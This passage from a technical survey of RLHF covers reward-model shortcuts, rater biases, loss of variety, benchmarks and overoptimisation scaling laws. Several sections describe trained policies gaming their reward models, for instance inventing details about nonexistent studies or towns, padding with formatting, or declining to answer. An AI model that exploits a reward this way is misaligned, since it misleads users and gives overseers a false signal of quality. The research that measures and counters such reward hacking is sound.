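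Tülu 3's safety score fell by more than noise of this size could explain. The score also fell at 70 billion parameters, from 94.4 to 88.3, but by only one point at 405 billion. Olmo's safety score rose, so this sequence of stages does not always reduce safety.

Newer recipes use preference training for narrower purposes. The Arabic-centred models in *Jais 3* (2026) were prone to getting stuck in loops of repeated text after SFT, and a preference stage followed specifically to correct this. *Rufus-Air* puts RLHF last, after six stages of RL for reasoning, code, instruction following and tool use, to improve open-ended responses that can't be graded automatically.

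### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Training can only multiply probabilities that the reference policy already assigns, but a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so this limit doesn't show whether feedback teaches new abilities or only brings out existing ones. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The base model should catch up as k grows if training only makes good answers more frequent, but the trained model should stay ahead if training adds abilities.

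On mathematics, base models often match RL-trained models when given many attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites this finding, by Yue and colleagues in 2025, as the main reason for thinking that RL mostly makes models produce solutions they could already find. Karouzos and colleagues found that every 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, including the base model, solved 94–97% of GSM8K questions within 16 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematical model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and found that the model before RL solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of RL training, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three.

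Many of these studies use base models whose pretraining data is secret, and Ettinger and colleagues warn that this data may include the test questions. A base model that has seen a problem will appear to have had the ability all along. Ettinger and colleagues therefore released a version of Olmo 3 trained by RL directly from the base model, using prompts they checked against the pretraining data.

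The best evidence on the other side comes from longer tasks. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent (a model that looks up information over many steps) built on the open model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of RL, the agent's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. But failing sixteen times is weak evidence that a model can't do a task, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has only a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen.

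An experiment by Yuan and colleagues, described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), controlled what the models knew. The researchers taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld examples of combining them as f(g(x)). RL then helped the models learn the combination and apply it in new settings. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL builds new chains of reasoning by improving steps the model can already do. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a thousand tries. If training raises each step to 95%, it solves the problem about 60% of the time, so users see solutions that the model almost never produced before, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

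Olmo's DPO stage also improved pass@k on the AIME competition problems, which Ettinger and colleagues take as a sign that it extended what the model could do. But the preferred responses came from a stronger model, so the training brought in outside knowledge as well as a judgment of which responses were better. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) treats this distinction as the important one, arguing that rewards help create abilities when they are combined with search, interaction or new information that changes what the model can reach.

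For short training on familiar kinds of mathematics, most of the gain seems to be in reliability. Longer training and tasks with many steps can add more, but how much is hard to predict. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied whether RL could teach a model, in a small artificial world, to switch its approach after failing. The outcome depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to include a success with the new approach. When that number was near the borderline, the outcome depended on chance, so a single training run could mislead in either direction.

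Nearly all of this evidence concerns verifiable rewards. The InstructGPT results give a hint about human preferences. A better prompt made GPT-3 more competitive without any training, so GPT-3 was already capable of at least that part of the improvement. Reliability is still a large gain for users, who usually see only one response.

### The loss of variety

As training makes some responses more common, others must become rarer. Karouzos and colleagues measured the effect on variety in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, across 15 tasks, and calculated how far apart the responses were in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. The Instruct version answers without written reasoning.

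| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Much of the loss of variety therefore came from imitation, before training used any preferences or rewards. Karouzos and colleagues think this happened because the Think model learned from only two related teachers, whose responses were alike. The Instruct model learned from a wider range of sources and kept more variety, which DPO then reduced by making the less favoured responses rarer. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the Instruct model's training began from the Think model's SFT version, and nobody has yet retrained the same model with only the number of teachers changed. Models trained by RL directly from the base model kept 93% of their variety on average, but they were far less accurate.

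Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, less than 10% of the loss remained on the HumanEval coding test, but 57–64% remained on mathematics and 83% on following checkable instructions. For stories, a narrower range is itself a drawback. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time, but 16 stories on the same prompt amounted to about 2.6 distinct ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model. The Think model's wording became more varied, so a reader who compared only the phrasing would miss the repetition.

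Asking a model the same question several times also helps less when its answers vary less. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4, because the Think model's answers were nearly always the same. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate, since that answer was often the misconception the question was testing for.

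## What do raters and reward models mistake for quality?

Reward training can make a policy consistently produce the kinds of responses that the scores overrate. Some of these scoring errors come from the people who compare responses, and others arise when the reward model generalises from their choices.

### What raters get wrong

InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, as did OpenAI researchers judging Reddit summaries. This could be because raters always agree on 46% of comparisons and choose at random on the rest, in which case no reward model can predict a rater's choice more than 73% of the time. Or every comparison might have a better response that 84% of raters recognise and the rest miss by mistake, since two such raters agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. A good reward model could then predict a rater's choice 84% of the time.

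Some pairs of responses give raters little reason to prefer either one. Lambert gives an example in which ChatGPT asked a user to choose between two responses with almost the same content. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels record a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on the context, and some no preference at all. Raters can also disagree because a prompt is ambiguous or because their values differ, according to research cited in *Hidden Consensus* (2026). A reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent two different but defensible judgments of the same response.

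Training usually ignores how strong a preference was. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which raters compared two responses on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. The researchers then kept only which response the rater preferred, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

Limited time and expertise should make rating errors more likely. A rater with two minutes can judge an answer's layout and tone but can't check ten facts, and a rater who never studied physics may not notice a mistake in a physics answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, differences in expertise, standards that drift over time and a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common problems, but it doesn't measure them. Outsiders would struggle to measure them because, as Lambert reports, no open model as of 2026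 comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that a rater's own state can also bias labels. They suggest that sustained work stress could shift raters' preferences, perhaps towards responses that offer early and intense emotional validation. Their paper contains a hypothesis, five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less from comparing responses.

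Their statistical argument holds for any bias that raters share. Suppose rested raters prefer the correct, plain answer about the Apollo 11 moonwalk to the wrong one 73% of the time, while tired raters choose at random. If each group supplies half the labels, the correct answer wins 61.5% of comparisons, and the gap in reward shrinks from 1 point to 0.47. Training still favours the correct answer, but less strongly. Now suppose tired raters prefer the warmer, wrong answer 73% of the time. If each group again supplies half the labels, their preferences cancel out and the gap disappears. If tired raters supply more than half, the wrong answer gets the higher reward. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't fix this, and checking whether raters agree might not reveal the bias, because raters who share it agree with one another.

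### How a reward model learns shortcuts

A reward model's loss falls when it predicts the raters' choices better, whatever clue it uses. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) call a clue a shortcut if it correlates with preferred responses in the training data but isn't what people wanted. A reward model that relies on a shortcut fails when a response has the clue but not the quality, or the reverse.

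Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such clues in 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models use for training. When only one of the two responses used a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model with no other information would minimise its loss by scoring the structured response log(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64 points higher. At β = 0.25, that difference is enough to multiply the odds of a list over the same answer in prose by about 13. The raters may not have cared about lists at all, since the responses with lists may also have had better content.

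To separate style from content, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, structure, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. The model then rewrote each exaggerated answer to undo the change, so that both versions in a pair were model rewrites. For each feature, three people voted on each of 100 pairs, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

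On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority vote on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. In one pair, the specific answer said that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one said that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but at −0.12 with people's. Disagreement was only about 15% for structure, because the reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and people mostly did too. The rewriting could not always hold content fixed. Making an answer vague also removes information, which makes preferring the vague answer a worse mistake.

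Reward models can also mistake a confident tone for quality, although not all do. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared two small reward models, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.2. They trained both on comparisons from the same pool, but gave the Qwen-based model fewer so that both would be 79.8% accurate. They then trained policies against each reward model and asked those policies about some 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist.

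| Policy | Invents details about things that don't exist | Leaves ordinary factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before RL | 83% | 10% |
| Llama, before RL | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen, Qwen-based reward | 97% | 10% |
| Llama, Qwen-based reward | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen, Llama-based reward | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, Llama-based reward | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen-based reward model scored invented specifics 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty on responses written before RL. The Llama-based one came to favour responses that looked diligent, such as explanations of how to look up the answer. Policies trained with it invented much less, but mainly because they had stopped answering. Neither reward model's scores reflected factual accuracy, since an answer that adopted a user's wrong suggestion scored about as well as one that didn't.

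Wang and colleagues also deleted features from responses and rescored them to measure how much each feature had raised the reward beyond any gain in true quality, which they took to be the average score of two stronger reward models. For the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen-based reward, formatting explained 35% of the excess reward gained during training. Under the Llama-based reward, it explained at most 4%. In three popular open models, Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during preference training, then stayed level through the final stage, which used verifiable rewards.

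*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and Gemma favour different values even when trained on the same preference data, and traces the differences to the pretrained models. Cleaner preference data alone may therefore leave some biases in place.

### How researchers test reward models

Researchers usually test a reward model by checking whether it scores a known better response above worse ones. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the score depends on substance or style. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the easy comparisons the correct response is more elaborate, in the normal ones the styles match, and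 in the hard ones the incorrect response is more elaborate.

One of the prompts is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

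In 2024, leading reward models averaged 46.6% on the hard comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. Newer ones do much better, as these scores from *Patterning in Practice* (2026) show. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a newer series of open reward models, listed here by number of parameters.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
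| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7 billion | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4 billion | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

Within the newer series, larger models score about the same as smaller ones on easy comparisons, where style favors the right answer, but 15 points higher on hard ones, where style favors the wrong answer. Larger reward models therefore seem to rely more on substance. The 8-billion-parameter model still loses over 20 points on the hard comparisons. It is also one of the two models that Wang and colleagues used to define true quality, so their measurements of undeserved reward may miss shortcuts that the stronger models share.

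*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of skills. On most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must score one good response above three worse ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A separate set covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the right ones.

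The best reward model in the 2025 *RewardBench 2* results, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1. It scored 98.4 on recognising answers that stay on topic and 96.7 on safety, but only 84.6 on factual accuracy, 77.6 on maths and 66.3 on precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". Stanford AIMS Lab's page for *RewardBench 2*, which covers 188 models, lists the test as not saturated, meaning there is still room to improve. The lab lists the original *RewardBench* as saturated.

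### Why a more accurate reward model may not train a better policy

Malik and colleagues checked whether a reward model's score on their test, RewardBench 2, predicts how useful the model is. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from a Tülu 3 model, on tasks that included maths, code and factual recall. These scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen responses.

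The link was much weaker for training. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tülu 3 model with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 over nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised its average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO. The benchmark could identify poor reward models but not rank the decent ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the Tülu model at all, apparently because they had started from a different model than it had. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

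One explanation is that best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, while PPO also depends on the gaps between their scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n. For training, they prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to 1 / V^(1/3). Here V is the variance of the rewards over the starting policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts, so cutting V to an eighth doubles the bound.

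They tested this by training a model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models. They made one of these by compressing the true reward without changing its ranking, so it had perfect accuracy but very small gaps between scores. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, but at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. A simple average of variance and accuracy correlated best, at 0.94. The experiment deliberately included an accurate reward model that worked poorly for training, so the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy mattered more with longer training. True reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models than under the true reward itself, and sometimes fell. In another experiment, training against the reward model with the highest variance raised that model's own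 score the most, but not true quality, because the reward model was inaccurate.

The same problem can affect AI judges that score responses during training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an accurate judge with 8 billion parameters gave nearly identical scores to all four responses in each group the researchers examined. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters varied its scores more, and training with its scores produced the better policy.

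Accuracy also treats every ranking error as equally serious. Mixing up two answers that the policy almost never gives does little harm, while mixing up its two most common answers can ruin the training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting each error by how much it would harm training. The adjusted scores usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak. Overall accuracy also doesn't show what kind of errors a reward model makes. The Qwen-based and Llama-based reward models above were equally accurate, yet policies trained with one learned to invent details, and policies trained with the other learned to avoid answering.

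### Forecasting the effect of a change

It may be more informative to score the responses of the particular policy that a reward model is going to train. In November 2026, largely the same team published a way to do this, in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026). Developers who want to change a reward model first sample about 16 responses per prompt from the current policy and score them with both the old and the new version. For any feature f, such as length, the forecast is

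change in f ≈ κ · Cov(f, r_new − r_old)

The covariance is calculated within each prompt, then averaged over prompts. This is the earlier approximation for weak optimisation, applied to a change in reward. It uses κ instead of 1/β because training may stop before it reaches the target.

To test the forecasts, Wang and colleagues edited reward models to give more or less credit for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They fixed their forecasts before starting 54 training runs from six versions of a small Qwen policy. Two of the eight edits made responses grow out of control, and the researchers excluded them under a rule set beforehand. For the other six edits, the forecasts for the six policy versions agreed on the direction of 20 changes, and they were right about all 20. The forecasts also explained 82% of the variation in headings, list markers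 and length after 200 training steps.

A simpler forecast, based on how much the score drops when someone deletes a feature, explained only 50%. It failed mainly on length, where it explained 7%, compared with 84% for the covariance. None of the edits targeted length, but when headings gained reward, so did the longer responses that contained them. The fitted κ was between 41 and 49, compared with 1/β = 200 for a policy that reached its target, so after 200 steps the policy had made only about a quarter of the change that the formula implies.

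Quality was harder to forecast. Early in training, the covariance ranked the edits almost perfectly by how much undeserved reward they would produce, but by the end the ranking had reversed. The covariance's predictions held up when the researchers replaced the whole reward model with a better one instead of making targeted edits. These results come from one policy with 1.7 billion parameters, so the method still needs testing on larger models.

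### What the remedies fix

The most direct remedy is to train the reward model on examples in which the shortcut fails. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither response had a given feature, added an exaggerated form of it to the rejected response and trained on the new pairs. Average disagreement with human votes fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), but only 3.4 points for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user, because the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did and the extra training overcorrected them. Scores on the original RewardBench barely changed. The researchers did not test whether training a policy with the new reward models improved its answers.

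Ye and colleagues penalise the reward model when its scores correlate with any of several listed shortcuts, and report better accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons. Someone still has to think of each shortcut in advance. The penalty could also remove useful information, because some shortcuts correlate with real quality, as length did in the Reddit summaries.

Another approach is to keep updating the reward model as the policy changes. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model and adjust part of it after every training step. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses, this raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points over ordinary training. After a correction for length, the gain was 2.9 to 6.1 points, so longer answers probably account for some of the improvement. The updates use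 no new human judgments. They treat the reward model's highest-scoring response as better than its lowest-scoring one, so they can't correct the reward model when it ranks those two in the wrong order.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, instead estimate how far to trust each score. They check how closely the reward model's internal representation of a response matches typical examples of qualities such as correctness and harmlessness. The closeness of this match can flag a doubtful score but can't correct it. Using it as a measure of confidence during training raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval by 5.2 points.

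Training the reward model on more comparisons helps more broadly, but it doesn't remove the shortcuts. In the forecasting study, Wang and colleagues replaced a reward model trained on 3,000 comparisons with three others, trained on 20,000 or 80,000. Early in training, measured quality rose and undeserved reward fell with all three, most of all with the one trained on 80,000. Responses also became longer and more heavily formatted with all three.

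## Why does quality fall when a reward model is optimised too hard?

Training against a reward model often improves a policy for a while and then makes it worse, even though the reward score keeps rising. This is overoptimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score, a proxy for true quality, and developers need to know how far they can optimise it before true quality starts to fall.

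### A reward model in place of people

Finding that point with human raters would take a huge number of labels, because people would have to judge the policy's responses at many strengths of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and defined its score as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO.

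As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves and b how strongly overoptimisation pulls it back. (The second formula fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

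Quality peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b · d, so quality peaks at d = a/(2b) with a gain of a²/(4b), and the gain falls to zero at d = a/b, twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b · log d, so quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times the peak distance. At twice the peak distance, reinforcement learning still has 61% of its maximum gain.

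To use the first formula, a developer has to convert n into KL divergence. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n · U^(n−1), where U is the share of responses that score no higher. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses. For those responses log U averages −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, which makes d = 2.43. For n = 60,000 it is 10.0 nats, and d = 3.16. Sixty times as many samples therefore move the policy only 30% further. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

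Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2, with quality measured in standard deviations of the gold score. Quality then peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain at that point is 1.25 standard deviations, and losing all of it would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples per prompt. With these values, best-of-n could waste a lot of computation, but it could hardly make outputs worse than they were without it. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced.

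Gao and colleagues also print the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples it selected "A sponge", and with 100 it selected a description of a tornado full of sharp debris. The tornado answer had a much higher proxy score (0.90 instead of 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 instead of 0.48). Scores on single questions vary erratically, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

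KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning reached the same gold score at a much higher KL divergence, and a policy's KL divergence can also grow without affecting the gold or proxy score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### What moves the peak

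Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before quality peaked. In reinforcement learning, *a* stayed about the same as the proxy grew while *b* shrank, so by the formula the peak comes later and is higher.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the same data didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 of random guessing, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

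Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although a larger policy might be expected to find a reward model's flaws sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

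Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most of their runs. When they added it, the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalty made the policy settle earlier, so its effect on quality was like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. On this evidence, the penalty can keep a policy from going past the gold score's peak but can't raise that peak, and a developer without a gold score still has to guess where the peak is. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

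In some newer experiments with a penalty, the gold score levels off instead of falling. Wang and colleagues trained policies against Qwen-based and Llama-based reward models for 600 steps at β = 0.005. In one run, the gold score levelled off at step 370 while the proxy score kept climbing. Across pairings of policy and reward model, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward by the end of training. The gold score fell from its peak by at most 0.10 standard deviations.

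However, a flat average score can hide a serious failure. The policies that invented details about nearly every nonexistent study or town were among those whose gold scores held steady. The evaluation prompts rarely contained false premises or unanswerable questions, so this failure hardly affected the average.

### Noise slows the gains, and exploitation reverses them

A proxy can be wrong in two ways that have very different effects. One is random noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score s, the average true quality is then

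s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If true quality and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of any proxy gain is real, so responses that the proxy scores at +2 are worth +1 on average. Selecting harder keeps improving quality, but more slowly than the score rises. Researchers call this regressional Goodhart, after regression to the mean.

Noise of this kind can't make quality fall, so the fall that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause. One candidate is noise with rare but enormous errors. They think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may score length itself, and the policy will keep adding words long after they have stopped helping. The other shortcuts that reward models learn can fail in the same way. Gao and colleagues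 think noise mostly explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score at first, and exploitation mostly explains b, but they inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not test it separately.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which the proxy overrates a few rare, poor outputs. The average true reward starts at 0.31. Under the exact formula for the best policy, it rises to about 0.67 as β falls, then drops to 0.40 at β = 0.05. The proxy's errors are present from the start but do little harm until β is small enough to make the rare outputs common.

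### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, proposes one. If a developer has M comparisons and allows the policy a KL divergence of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

The theory treats each response's true quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws exceeds the mean by at most σ · √(2 log m), and picking the best of m costs at most log m nats of KL divergence. A budget of K nats can therefore buy a gain of at most σ · √(2K), which matches the initial rise that Gao and colleagues measured. The data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those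 2M. If only a share p of responses suits a given prompt, both limits together give

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can reach this bound up to a constant factor. The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), the data provide no more useful information, so further optimisation can only fit the proxy's errors. The formula gives the best result possible with the data, so it explains why gains stop but not how far quality then falls.

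Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score for each M. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against fast growth with data than for the square root in √log M.

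The law implies that adding data improves quality very little. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.83 to 3.55, an increase of 26%. Another hundredfold increase, to 30 million, adds 17%. The fitted lines include a constant, so the measured percentages differ, but under any such line the second hundredfold increase adds only about five-sixths as much quality as the first. Each hundredfold increase also supports only log 100 = 4.6 more nats of optimisation. These figures assume more data of the same kind. Aouad and colleagues added prompts in a fixed order and never chose comparisons to correct the proxy's current mistakes, and they leave human preferences and actual policy training for future work.

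More data also reduces the share of the proxy gain that has no matching gold gain, which the peak alone doesn't show. When Wang and colleagues used best-of-n with 64 samples, that share fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

### The same pattern in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether quality still falls when models are optimised too hard with DPO or two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

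For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with weak penalties often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and got worse after that. The smallest model declined soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, so these results don't distinguish between the two shapes.

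The cause is that the DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the compared responses have changed relative to each other, which leaves open how much probability goes to other responses. Suppose raters compare only the plain and the hedged answer about the Apollo 11 moonwalk, and split evenly. The loss is then lowest if the two keep their original ratio of 5 to 3. The reference policy gives them 50% and 30%, leaving 20% for the wrong answer. A policy that gives them 0.5% and 0.3%, and the wrong answer 99.2%, has the same loss. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so many such solutions exist. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison and found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

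The usual training statistics are of little use for detecting overoptimisation. For DPO and SLiC, a model's win rate had almost no relation to how accurately its implied rewards ranked the comparisons. Correcting for length didn't remove the overoptimisation.

### Fresh labels

If policies do harm by moving beyond the reward model's training data, developers can collect new comparisons on what the policy now writes and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and a and b stay the same, the final gain becomes

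gain = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

Four rounds gain 1.39 · b · d more than a single round, and a fifth would add only 0.22 · b · d. The term containing a doesn't change, so on this account fresh labels reduce exploitation but not the loss from ordinary noise.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round, even with a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001), the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, though some overoptimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, as the formula would suggest.

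Training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of that advantage came from having more data, but a fixed-size sample from all rounds also prevented the collapse, so the freshness of the comparisons mattered too. Restarting the policy from the supervised fine-tuned model each round also helped. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, a policy that had overoptimised in an early round never recovered, even with a better reward model. By then it had lost much of the variety in its responses, so later training had fewer distinct responses to learn from.

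Developers can also use trusted "gold" scores during training. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy reward with the gold score for a random share of responses, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the response by a wide margin. When checks were rarer, the penalty was proportionally larger. Two AI judges compared each trained policy with the model before reinforcement learning. The policy trained without checks won 66.6% of comparisons. Checking 2% of responses with a heavy penalty raised this only to 67.2%, while checking 20% with a light penalty raised it to 71.4%. The rare, heavy penalties made training erratic because a few penalised responses dominated each update. In practice, the gold scores would have to come from experts or a much stronger model, and 20% of training responses is a lot to check.

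### Ensembles and cautious scores

Training several reward models and combining their scores can reduce this problem, on the assumption that they won't all make the same mistake. If true quality and error have equal variance, half of the gain in one reward model's score is a real gain in quality. Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth and raises the real share of the gain to 83%. If all five make the same errors, the share stays at half.

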